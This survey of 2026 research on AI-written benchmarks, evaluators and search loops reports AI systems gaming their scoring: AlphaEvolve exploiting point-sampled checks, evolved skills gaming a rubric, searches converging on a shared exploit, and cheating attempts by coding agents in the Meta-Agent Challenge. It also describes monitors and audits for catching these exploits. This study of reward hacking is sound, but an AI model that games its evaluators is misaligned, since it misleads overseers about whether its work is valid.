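A benchmark on which a strong model scores 98.0 out of 100 has almost no room to rank better models. With detailed direction, the agent produced one on which the same model scored 65.9. Advice during the work also helped. Progress on a third benchmark, which tests repairing bugs that silently spoil a model's training, had stalled after five rounds. Li and colleagues continued the run in two copies and gave one of them three instructions from a person, including one to build the tasks from complete source files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 64.2 on the benchmark from the copy with instructions and 88.1 on the other.

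Difficulty is a poor goal by itself, because an agent can make any benchmark hard by making the tasks impossible. AutoBenchmark therefore requires the agent's reference solution to score at least 0.9 under its own grading. Five language-model judges then review each version. They check whether it measures the intended ability, whether its materials and grading are correct, whether a better agent could solve it, whether progress on it would be useful, and whether it is sound overall. Only versions that pass all five reviews can be built on in the next round.

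The reviews found faults that couldn't be seen in the scores. In one version, files that should have contained only neutral evidence also held notes on what that evidence lacked. The task was to find those gaps, so the notes gave away the answers and the models scored near the maximum. From the scores alone, the subject would have seemed too easy. In another case, a version of Rebuttal Bench had the lowest score so far in its run but failed the review of task feasibility, so the agent had to go back to an earlier version.

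However, all five judges were Muse Spark 1.1, the same model that wrote the benchmarks, so they may share its mistaken assumptions, as self-tests do in VerifierBench.

Each benchmark also has only ten tasks, which each model attempts once per round. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 9.5, so the 6.3-point difference between the two versions of Graveyard Bench could easily be chance. The score of 98.0 comes from the only run without direction, and the agent chose a different subject in that run, so the gap between 98.0 and 65.9 partly reflects the choice of subject. The agent received detailed direction and selected sources together, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

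AutoBenchmark doesn't test whether the benchmarks rank models correctly, and one result suggests they may not. On the detailed version of Rebuttal Bench, Muse Glimmer scored 51.2, while Muse Spark 1.1, a much stronger model, scored 43.5. This may be noise, but the selection rule could also have caused it, because the rule picks the valid version on which Muse Spark 1.1 scores lowest.

### A metric from ten labelled examples

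*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Veritas) starts from ten reference examples instead of a written formula. Its system, Double Ratchet, has a collection of small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. It searches for a combination of detectors that agrees with the ten examples, and also uses the detectors' consensus on unlabelled outputs. A separate set of examples, kept out of the search, serves as an audit.

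The audit matters because ten labels are easy to match by accident. If each label were either good or bad, a metric that assigned labels at random would match all ten with probability 1/1,024. A search through 5,000 such metrics would find about five that matched every label.

Zhang and colleagues judged the metric by how much an agent improved with it. The agent writes and revises its own skills, and the metric determines which ones it keeps. The system revises the metric along with the skills. The researchers compared the agent's gains on unseen tasks with its gains when the same process used correct answers or, for report writing, the best available rubric. Across code generation, database queries and report writing, the gains with the evolved metrics were 88% to 110% as large. For example, if correct answers raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, a gain 88% as large would raise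 it to 58.8%.

This is stronger evidence of usefulness than agreement with a few labels, but it doesn't show that the metric is right everywhere. In report writing, the evolved skills gamed the rubric. An independent judge detected this, and adding one detector fixed it. Afterwards, a judge that knew the task preferred the new reports to those from before the process in 77% of comparisons that had a winner. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the labelled examples, it became a detector that no longer distinguished good work from bad.

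*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang et al., 2026) takes a similar approach to applications such as travel planning and clinical notes, where user feedback is often scarce. The system builds metrics from a small amount of that feedback, partly by retrieving existing metrics.

### What people still supply

| System | What people supply | What the system decides | How the researchers check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
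| EvalBuilder | An existing benchmark and seven models' scores on it | The tasks and the scoring code | Agreement with the benchmark's ranking |
| AutoBenchmark without direction | General rules and review criteria | What to measure, the tasks and the grading | Difficulty, and reviews by a language model |
| AutoBenchmark with detailed direction | The subject, much of the design and the source material as well | The tasks and the grading | Difficulty, and reviews by a language model |
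| Double Ratchet | Ten reference examples and a separate set for the audit | How to combine detectors into a metric | The gains an agent makes with the metric |

EvalBuilder requires a working but resource-intensive evaluator. This suits a team that wants a substitute that uses fewer resources, but a new objective has no such evaluator to imitate. Ten examples are much easier to provide if someone can recognise good work. For an objective such as a better battery material, even recognising good work may require laboratory measurements.

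AutoBenchmark without direction comes closest to a new objective, but it also has the weakest check because there is no reference ranking. The reviewers can reject a benchmark with visible faults, but they can't confirm that a higher score means a better model.

A tester could get a firmer answer by supplying the goal and withholding the scoring function, as VerifierBench does for verifiers. In circle packing, the agent would write a scoring function, and the tester would run it on layouts, including illegal ones, from different stages of several earlier searches. Pairwise accuracy would measure how well the function ranks these layouts. EvalBuilder's results suggest using layouts the agent has never seen. The tester should also report accuracy separately for pairs among the best layouts, because those comparisons determine which layout the search returns.

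## Testing a self-written scoring function during search

A fixed test set tests an evaluator on candidates chosen in advance. A search generates its own candidates and keeps the ones that score best, including bad ones that the evaluator wrongly favours. An evaluator can therefore agree with the reference on every hidden test case and still fail when a search runs thousands of candidates through it.

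### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) apply this to automated discovery in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, with an example from their own search for faster solvers of a logic problem. One of their scoring functions used a solver's results on smaller problems to predict how much computation it would need on problems with 2,000 variables. The function ranked one solver second out of 414, although the system had only run that solver on problems with up to 320 variables. A solver that had already handled 1,810 variables came sixth. The function favored the first solver because its results on small problems followed a smooth curve almost perfectly.

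A simple model shows why selection makes errors matter more. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations a and b. Among candidates whose score is s above the average, the expected error is

s × b² / (a² + b²).

If the error is half as variable as the quality (b = a/2), scores and quality have a correlation of 0.89, which would look excellent on a test set. But on average a fifth of a high-scoring candidate's lead is still error, and the amount of error grows as the search pushes the score up. The model understates the problem because it treats the errors as random noise, while in practice a search can find a specific gap in the evaluator and return to it repeatedly.

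In their 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve and mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in the set-up instead of finding a genuine solution. Some gaps arose because the evaluator checked a condition on a whole function only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at every multiple of 0.01. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Other gaps came from unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the set-up.

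A milder version of the problem arose when Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for infinitely many prime numbers, because a program can only score it on finitely many. In one run, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on a published construction by adding tricks that happened to work well for small primes. For some other constructions, they asked a second AI system, Deep Think, to derive a general formula and prove it, including for primes that the scoring function never tested. They checked the formula against the measured sizes for several primes, and in one case a third system turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

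### What share of accepted candidates is valid

For a pass-or-fail verifier, a short calculation shows how much an acceptance is worth. Let p be the share of the search's candidates that are valid, T the true positive rate, and F the false positive rate, which is the share of invalid candidates that the verifier accepts. Of N candidates, pN are valid, and the verifier accepts pTN of them. The other (1 − p)N are invalid, and it accepts (1 − p)FN of those. N cancels, so the share of accepted candidates that are valid is

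pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

GPT-6 Astra's verifiers in VerifierBench had T = 67.4% and F = 5.4%. For 1,000 candidates, that gives:

| Valid candidates (p) | Valid and accepted | Invalid and accepted | Share of accepted that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 337 | 27 | 93% |
| 20% | 135 | 43 | 76% |
| 7.4% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1% | 7 | 53 | 11% |

The same verifier is fairly trustworthy when a fifth of the candidates are valid but nearly useless when only one in a hundred is. The second case matters more for automated search because people use search on problems where most attempts fail.

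For 90% of accepted candidates to be valid at p = 1%, with T unchanged, F would have to fall to about 0.08%, which means accepting about one in 1,300 invalid candidates. Confirming a rate that low with a fixed test set would take about 4,000 invalid cases for a single verifier, because even if it rejects all n invalid cases in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on F is about 3/n. VerifierBench has about 15 invalid cases per task.

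The calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that the search produces the same kinds of candidates as the test set contains. Yin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 7.4% of the deliberate attacks in the test set. If the search's invalid candidates were all like these attacks, the share at p = 1% would fall from 11% to 8%.

The second assumption is that average rates describe the verifier in use. The rates above are averages over 222 verifiers, about a third of which rejected everything. Including that third lowers T and F by the same factor, so it doesn't change the result pooled over all tasks if p is the same for every task. But a search normally uses one verifier, whose rates may be far from the average.

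The formula treats the rates as fixed, but F rises during a search if a false positive becomes a parent and passes on its flaw.

### How a search raises the false positive rate

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that in the worst run on a transaction-scheduling task, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. F was therefore above one third in that run, whatever its starting value. Three of the five scoring programs in the paper accepted candidates that skipped most of the task.

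Repeating the evaluation doesn't expose this kind of error. One of the paper's tasks was to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The simulator calculated the price from network data that the candidate submitted, so the calculated price could be a fraction of the true cost. Running the simulator again gave the same low price, and only a comparison with the original network revealed the problem.

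An evaluator can lack even a very simple check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which entries a language model keeps in its cache when space is limited. One mutation removed the step that cut the list of entries to the permitted length, so the program kept every entry, and the evaluator never checked the length.

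People who write evaluators try to anticipate such exploits, with partial success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user's run created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. According to the study, an agent that reviewed each set-up before the search, using a prompt that listed known exploits, was effective at finding the common ones, but others still often emerged during the search.

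A second approach is to inspect candidates as they appear. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, in which a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the evaluator and excludes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. In the example with p = 1%, an inspector that caught 80% of the false positives and flagged no valid candidates would raise the valid share of accepted candidates from 11% to 39%. But the inspector is also an evaluator, so the search may find candidates that get past it too.

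Zhang and colleagues combined many scoring functions. Agents wrote new ones during the search, and the system gave more weight to those whose rankings agreed with the rest. The solver that the single function had ranked second came 172nd in the combined ranking. But functions can also agree because they share a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish an informative majority from an "echo chamber". Searches that used the combination also didn't always find better solvers. Two runs with the single function found solvers that could handle problems with up to 2,560 and 640 variables, and a similar run with the combination reached 1,280.

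A tester can check an agent's evaluator during search by saving candidates from every stage and scoring them afterwards with the reference evaluator, without showing the agent the results. If the agent's scores keep rising while the reference scores level off or fall, the search has started to exploit the evaluator. Two comparison runs with the same budget help explain the result. One uses the reference evaluator in the loop, which shows how much performance the search loses by using the agent's evaluator instead. The other draws the same number of independent candidates and picks the best with the agent's evaluator, which shows how much of the improvement comes from evolution rather than repeated attempts.

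### VeriEvolve

In *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes an evaluator and then uses it to run a search. Their main experiment uses 30 file-management tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Each task comes with a human-written verifier, which can take an expert several hours to write. VeriEvolve cannot use this verifier, but the researchers use it to check the results.

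The process has three stages:

1. *Build.* From the instruction and the initial files, a model describes end states that should pass or fail, including near misses. Ordinary software creates them as real folders and files. The model then writes an evaluator, which must accept at least 90% of the correct states and reject at least 80% of the near misses.
2. *Freeze and search.* The evaluator stays fixed while the system improves an agent's workflow. The workflow has five steps, from understanding the task to tidying up the result, and the system collects alternative prompts for them. It usually tries five combinations per round, for up to 15 rounds. The evaluator returns a verdict, a partial score and a list of failed checks, which guide the next prompts.
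3. *Revise.* If the evaluator has accepted a wrong end state, the system compares that state with one from a stronger agent. It turns the differences into new pairs of test cases and edits the evaluator. The new version must reject the wrong state and keep all the earlier verdicts. The search then starts again.

The first stage guards against the most common failure in VerifierBench. Each task has only one or two correct states, so an evaluator must accept all of them to reach 90%, and one that rejects everything can't pass. A faulty evaluator can still pass if it shares a mistake with the model-written correct states, as in VerifierBench's self-tests.

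The evaluators' verdicts matched those of the human-written verifiers on all 141 of the system's own test cases. In a harder test, the evaluators judged 122 distinct end states that two agents later produced while working on the tasks, and were right on 113 of them (93%). One agent used Claude Sonnet and the other used a weaker model, GLM-5.2.

| End states | Valid ones accepted | Invalid ones accepted |
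|---|---|---|
| The system's own test cases | 34 of 34 | 0 of 107 |
| Distinct states produced by the two agents | 41 of 47 | 3 of 75 |
| The weaker agent's final states | 18 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The same three false positives appear in the last two rows. They make up a larger share of the final states partly because each task has only one final state, while failed searches left many other invalid states along the way. Two of the three existed before evolution began, so the search found only one new gap in this experiment.

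With the search, the weaker agent solved 18 tasks instead of 6, and the stronger agent solved all 30 instead of 27, according to the human-written verifiers. VeriEvolve's evaluators accepted 21 of the weaker agent's final states, of which 18 (86%) were valid. That share would be much lower on harder tasks. If only 1% of the weaker agent's final states had been valid, rather than 60%, the same error rates would make only about 4% of accepted states valid.

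The false positives came from ordinary gaps in the evaluators' checks. In a task to convert text files to upper case, the evaluator ignored differences in spaces and line breaks at the ends of the text. In another task, it didn't check that the corrected code was present. The third task was to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in every empty folder. The evaluator checked only five of the eight empty folders, and the weaker agent's result had no placeholders in the other three. The original test cases didn't expose this gap because their only example of missing placeholders omitted all of them.

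The third stage fixed all three evaluators. The fix for the folder task was three lines of code, and the weaker agent then found a solution that also passed the human-written verifier. It still couldn't solve the other two tasks.

Revising an evaluator based on search results can also add checks for things the agent didn't do. In the folder task, a file-synchronisation program created a duplicate folder after the agent had finished. The system treated this as another difference from the stronger agent's result and added a check for it. Li and colleagues discovered the cause and excluded that round.

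#### The verifier that VeriEvolve still needs

VeriEvolve doesn't show any model the human-written verifiers or their verdicts, but the researchers used those verdicts in three ways between stages. They admitted an evaluator to the search only if it agreed with the human-written verifier on at least 85% of its test cases. They also used the verifier to find the false positives and to confirm that the stronger agent's results were correct before using them as examples for a revision.

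An agent with a new objective would have to make these decisions another way. Li and colleagues used the saved results to test flagging an accepted state from the weaker agent whenever it differed from the stronger agent's. This would have caught all three false positives but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct states. Revising the evaluator based on one of those correct states could make it reject valid work. The stronger agent isn't a safe reference either, because in a smaller experiment with the note-taking service Notion, VeriEvolve's evaluator accepted one of the stronger agent's results that the official verifier rejected.

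The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the evaluators' guidance, because Li and colleagues ran each condition once and didn't test the same number of independent attempts for comparison. The weaker agent could make up to 75 attempts per task, so some of its 12 extra successes may have come from repetition. Repetition alone would not identify which attempts had succeeded, though, and the evaluators did that well.

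Agents can also fail a task even with a good evaluator. On 21 database tasks, VeriEvolve built 18 evaluators, and 15 passed the 85% test. Both agents solved the same three of the 15 tasks with passing evaluators and failed the other 12.

### Janus and costly tests

In many fields a trustworthy evaluator exists, but each test takes hours or days. A proxy evaluator can reduce the number of tests, but a search may drive the proxy's scores away from real performance. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with laboratory measurements of a fluorescent protein. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

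Janus keeps rewriting its proxies while the search runs. A language model writes each proxy as a short program, using knowledge of the field, and Janus adjusts the program's numbers to fit the real test results so far. In one example, the proxy predicted how many computers can send data at once before a network starts dropping packets. Given 12 simulations to learn from, the program was off by an average of half a step on the tested scale, while the best of five standard statistical methods was off by more than two steps.

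The system keeps several proxies and gives each more weight in the parts of the search where its recommendations have worked. It scores the proxies mainly on whether they rank the best candidates at the top, which addresses the weakness of measures that count every pair equally. When Liu and colleagues instead scored the proxies by rank correlation over all candidates, the final improvement shrank by 3% on a network task and 38% on an optics task.

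In Janus, a proxy's score can only qualify a candidate for a real test. A candidate must pass that test before it can become a parent, so a proxy's mistake wastes a test but doesn't spread through the population. Janus also sends some candidates to the real evaluator without using proxy scores, which gives it a chance to find good designs that all the proxies score too low.

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that used only real tests. Janus needed 59% fewer real tests, on average, to reach 99% of that search's final improvement.

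| Task | Real tests without proxies | Real tests with Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network queue management | 222 | 100 |
| Optical wavelength splitter | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 |
| Delivery of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

Each figure comes from three runs per method, and some of the counts are small. The "real" tests in these five tasks were also simulations, so the results show that Janus can save simulator runs, but not that its designs would work in a physical battery or reactor. Janus calibrates its proxies against a complete evaluator that people supplied, so it reduces the simulator runs needed to pursue a known objective. An agent with a new objective would first need a trustworthy test to calibrate its proxies against.

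### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change during the search but limits when and how. The system improves agents by having them edit their own code. Some agents do tasks, such as writing programs or papers, while others review the work and help decide which versions the search favours.

The search runs in periods called epochs. One frozen reviewer scores every candidate in an epoch by the same standard. Meanwhile, the search produces new reviewers and tests them on an *anchor*, a held-out set of examples with known answers. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor.

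The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's success rate instead of the raw rate. For a reviewer with S right answers and E wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + E) distribution. A reviewer that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, and one that is right on 70 of 100 gets about 0.62. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw rate because a high rate on a small sample is more likely to be due to luck.

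After a reviewer is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on it. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of candidates stayed almost the same (rank correlation of at least 0.90), so the new reviewer had little influence on the search.

The benefit varied between tasks:

- *Programming.* On DeepSWE, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without the changing reviewer. Both searches also used the benchmark's own tests.
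- *Mathematical proofs.* The best agent's proofs averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a system that people had designed by hand. The hand-designed system won full marks more often, on 55.0% of proofs against 48.3%. Without the search's own grader on the panel of three, the averages were about equal.
- *Scientific papers.* For a similar search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of those from a search with a fixed reviewer.

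One of the four paper reviewers came from the new system. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rate is still about 1.6 times as high as before. But no human reviewed the papers, so part of the gain could come from learning what AI reviewers accept. The strictest of the other three reviewers accepted only 2% of the new papers, compared with 1% before.

The reviewers in the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this known bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the anchor. Like VeriEvolve, this method uses the search's own output to find and fix a flaw in the evaluator. However, rewarding these rejections is justified only if the papers deserved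 them, and nobody checked whether some were good.

For programming, the anchor includes the benchmark's tests, and for papers and proofs it consists of human decisions and grades. These anchors can also have gaps, as the Veritas audit found for DeepSWE's tests. In a blog post on the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that the selection rule must keep some ground truth to stop the evaluator from drifting. They acknowledge that this also ties the evaluator to what the ground truth can already measure. An agent could revise its evaluator for a new objective in the same way, but only after someone had labelled enough examples to form an anchor.

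### Evolution without an Oracle

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) run the search with no "oracle", meaning a scoring function that a computer can calculate objectively. Their system, MADE, uses a language model's judgment instead.

One agent breaks the user's request into specific requirements, such as "the chart must have a title." A second agent writes candidate solutions, and a third judges whether each one meets each requirement. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets. The judge also explains what is wrong, and the writer uses the explanation to revise the better candidates. The experiments used four candidates and three rounds, with GPT-4.1 nano as the writer and GPT-4o as the judge.

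On DevAI, a set of 55 software-development tasks, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9% over the three rounds. The share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, a drop from two tasks to one that could easily be chance. Still, the large gain in requirements met produced no gain in fully solved tasks, so, as in circle packing, passing more checks doesn't always make a better candidate.

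The other results look better but are harder to interpret. The share of difficult writing instructions followed in full rose from 72% to 95%. Average scores rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on a set of reasoning and language tasks, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on chart drawing. On the last two sets of tasks, the judge agent also graded the final results. Its grades may overstate the improvement because the search had selected candidates that this judge scored highly. The chart scores have some outside support because the judge compared each chart with a reference image.

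Zhao and colleagues tested the judge by adding noise to the charts and by making its answers more random. Its scores stayed consistent, especially for charts it rated highly. This rules out some random error, but not the consistent errors that a search can exploit.

MADE's only external checks are the benchmarks' requirements and reference images, and a new objective would have neither. A tester could add an external check at modest cost by having people grade a random sample of candidates from the first and last rounds without knowing which round each came from. If the judge's scores rose between those rounds and the human grades did not, the search would have become better only at producing candidates that the judge scores highly.

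## Testing whether an agent can run the search itself

VeriEvolve writes its own evaluators, but people wrote the procedure that runs the search. To pursue a new objective without help, an agent would also have to write that procedure or make each search decision itself during the run.

### The decisions in a search loop

Every search loop has to settle the same few matters:

- *What to keep.* A loop can store every valid candidate or only the best few.
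- *What to build on.* Always changing the best candidate so far is quick, but the search gets stuck if that candidate leads nowhere.
- *How to preserve variety.* FunSearch uses separate populations, often called islands. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates by features such as program length and keeps the best of each kind.
- *How to spend the budget.* With 1,600 samples from a model, a loop can try 16 changes to each of 100 successive parents, or one change to each of 1,600.
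- *When to restart.* A fresh start can free a stalled search, but it costs time and may repeat old mistakes.
- *When to stop.* An agent that stops early leaves budget unused. One that continues may damage a good solution and has to notice that an earlier version was better.

Elaborate answers to these questions may not help. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 fixed strategies in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, giving each the same number of model samples. Their baseline takes the best program so far, asks the model for several changes to it, scores them and repeats. The other strategies add components such as random exploration, islands or tree search, up to the full OpenEvolve procedure. The researchers ran each strategy five times on each of 12 combinations of a model and a mathematical problem. They also ran the baseline 30 or 100 times on each combination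 to measure how much luck alone changes the result.

No strategy was reliably better than the baseline. The strongest one built on the best program 80% of the time and on a random earlier one the other 20%. After correcting for its selection as the best of 30 strategies, its advantage had a 68% probability of arising by chance. Without that correction, the probability was 2.3%, which would look significant. The full OpenEvolve procedure ranked last.

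Five runs per strategy could miss a modest advantage, and the models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, were far weaker than the best current ones. Some strategies did well on particular problems, though, so it may help to choose a strategy during the run. A run's best score at the halfway point predicted its final score well. Gupta and colleagues used their saved runs to simulate starting 12 searches with different strategies, keeping five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. This uses the equivalent of (12 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5 full runs. It reached an average final score of 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs and 82.49% for five runs of one randomly chosen strategy.

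### AgentDiscover

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison of 30 strategies as a reason to let the model plan the search. In its setup, people supply the problem and the evaluator. A coding agent decides which earlier attempts to look at, runs its own experiments and submits candidates. A server scores each candidate in a process the agent can't access, then returns the score and the number of submissions left.

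A database stores every idea and candidate, with its score and the candidates it came from. When the agent finds that it has stalled or that its growing conversation has become too costly, it records a lesson and ends the session. A new session starts with the same database but none of the old conversation.

One task was to reduce the number of processor cycles that a program needs on a simulated chip. All the systems used Claude Opus 5, and the table shows the fewest cycles each had reached at a given spend on the model:

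| Spend | AgentDiscover | CORAL | EvoX | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,016 | 1,257 | 1,225 | 1,248 |
| $50 | 976 | 1,214 | 1,153 | 1,213 |
| $100 | 960 | 1,148 | 1,098 | 1,174 |

Agents also run the search in CORAL. OpenEvolve follows a fixed procedure, and EvoX can replace its selection rule when progress stalls. A second run of each system gave the same winner, with 1,010 cycles for AgentDiscover and 1,139 for EvoX.

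AgentDiscover had the best score on seven of 11 mathematical and systems tasks and tied for best on the other four. All the systems used the same model and at most 100 candidates, but that limit doesn't equalise effort because AgentDiscover's agent can run many experiments before it submits anything. The comparisons at equal spend are therefore more informative. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also repeated nine tasks, and AgentDiscover had the better average on all nine.

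The agents made more than 2,500 database queries, which show how they searched. The most common type listed how often the agent had tried each idea and each idea's best score, the same information that standard exploration rules use. When variants of one idea held all the top places on a data-transfer task, an agent looked up the best result from a different idea. Another query searched the lessons from past sessions for algorithms that were recommended in several sessions but not used in any candidate.

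Restarts seemed to help. After more than five candidates without progress, searches that began a new session were more likely to improve than those that carried on. The agents often chose when to restart, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Better decisions or better tools?

The agent in AgentDiscover makes the search decisions, unlike the model in OpenEvolve. It can also run code before submitting a candidate, whereas OpenEvolve's model writes each candidate in a single reply. The extra tools alone could explain AgentDiscover's better results.

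*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the tools by comparing agents that can run their own experiments with the same agents when they can't. The system keeps a fixed archive and three islands, with an agent on each. In the version with experiments, each agent can run up to ten between scorings.

One task was to write a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The score is the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. The table gives averages over five runs, with the cost per run in brackets:

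| Model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% ($1.08) | 5.5% ($0.42) | 5.7% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% ($4.48) | 6.3% ($0.56) | 5.5% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% ($3.69) | 6.0% ($0.34) | 6.1% ($1.10) |

The agents scored 90 candidates per run, and OpenEvolve scored up to 180. At equal cost, AgenticEvolve beat OpenEvolve with DeepSeek and Qwen and roughly matched it with GLM. On a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop, AgenticEvolve again had the best average with every model.

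One run shows how the experiments helped. The items were 20 to 100 units in size and each bin held 150. Before its first submission, the agent generated 400 practice sequences and measured where the usual rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room, wasted space. Gaps of less than 20 units, too small for any item, made up 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated the eventual waste for each amount of remaining space and wrote a rule that puts each item where it reduces the expected waste most. On the hidden sequences, this single submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

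In the version without experiments, agents could still choose any program in the archive to continue from, while OpenEvolve uses a fixed rule to choose. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and OpenEvolve. In this set-up, the gain therefore seems to have come from the experiments and not from the agents' choice of what to build on. But with five runs per method and small, cheap models, they could have missed a modest benefit from that choice.

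A more direct test keeps the tools the same and changes only who makes the search decisions. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same coding agent the same evaluator and budget in two versions of their system, EvoTrias. In one, a controller chose the parents and decided which lessons to save and when to change direction. In the other, the agent did all this itself. The controller-run version scored higher on both tasks, averaging 2.6340 against 2.6253 on circle packing and 0.760 against 0.639 on a signal-processing task over three runs. The agent-run version also used 19% to 28% more tokens.

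EvoTrias and AgentDiscover handle memory differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the agent-run version of EvoTrias, the agent reread a history that grew with every round. AgentDiscover discards the conversation between sessions and retrieves past results with short queries. Each team also had more reason to tune its own system than the alternative.

Agents did better in other comparisons. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for fixed workflows over general-purpose coding agents. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), an agent loop with few human-written rules did better than other frameworks when each could score 820 candidates. Agents can apparently run a search about as well as many fixed procedures, but it is much less clear that their search decisions are the reason.

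### Searching for a better agent

In two other tests, each candidate is itself an agent or the harness around one. Both tests supply the objective and the scores:

| Test | Objective | Feedback during the work | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Agent Challenge | Write an agent that solves as many problems as possible in one field | Which practice problems it solved, and its overall accuracy | Hidden problems |
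| Evo-Bench | Improve one harness for web search, office work and general tasks | Scores and full records of the attempts on 160 visible tasks | 448 hidden tasks |

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to write an agent for each of five fields, including mathematics and software repair. The new agents had to run on a fixed, smaller model. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and field beat the human-built baseline on average, and two of those did so narrowly (0.744 against 0.733, and 0.557 against 0.555). The low success rate is more striking because the baseline in the three reasoning fields was apparently just a minimal agent with standard prompts. The strongest model tested was Claude Opus 4.7, so newer ones may do better.

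Results varied widely between runs. On software repair, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.600, 0.512 and 0.216 in three attempts at the same assignment. Many agents managed their time badly, and some wrote programs that didn't save partial answers and so scored zero when time ran out. How often an agent requested a score was only weakly related to its final result, but agents that worked longer between requests tended to do better. Lu and colleagues caught attempts to cheat in five runs, but none of the attempts raised a score.

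The agents came closer to human work in *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models a bare harness that scored 29.7 and allowed 20 rounds of revision over 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's final harness scored 46.3 and Claude Opus 4.8's scored 45.8, against 47.5 for a combination of specialised harnesses built by people. Most of the gain was in web search, where GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 11.7 to 44.5 after building a search tool that the original harness lacked. On office work, where the missing piece was less obvious, its score rose only from 38.4 to 41.6.

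Models often had trouble deciding when to stop and keeping their best version. Only two used all 20 rounds, and they came first and eighth, so using every round didn't guarantee a high rank. Some of the others stalled or produced invalid code. Huang and colleagues think several models found a good harness early and then made it worse. This would lower their scores because the benchmark tests the last version, even if an earlier one was better. Each model had only one run, so its rank may partly reflect luck.

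*RHO* (2026) found a similar problem in robot control. Coding agents with unlimited turns ended their work early and scored 13% to 30%, far below a loop that kept starting new rounds of revision. It may therefore be better to let ordinary software decide when to stop, even if the agent makes the other decisions.

### A four-way test

A low score in any of these tests could come from poor ideas, poor search decisions or weak engineering. None of them requires the agent to write the evaluator that guides its search. A tester could measure the skills of writing an evaluator and running a search separately by testing all four combinations of a provided or agent-written evaluator with a provided or agent-written search loop.

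This is a proposed design, and the scores below are invented. The reference evaluator scores the final result of every run from 0 to 100, including runs in which the agent used its own evaluator.

| | Supplied loop | Agent's own loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplied evaluator** | 80 | 70 |
| **Agent's own evaluator** | 40 | 35 |

An agent that writes both parts scores 35. Supplying the loop raises the score by only 5 points, to 40, while supplying the evaluator raises it by 35, to 70. The agent's evaluator is therefore the weak part, and a better search loop would barely help. If the 70 and the 40 were swapped, the loop would be the weak part.

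Replacing the supplied loop with the agent's own lowers the score by 10 points with the supplied evaluator, but by only 5 with the agent's own evaluator. One possible reason is that a less effective search also finds fewer gaps in a faulty evaluator. If the agent scored 10 instead of 35 when it wrote both parts, the two weaknesses would be making each other worse.

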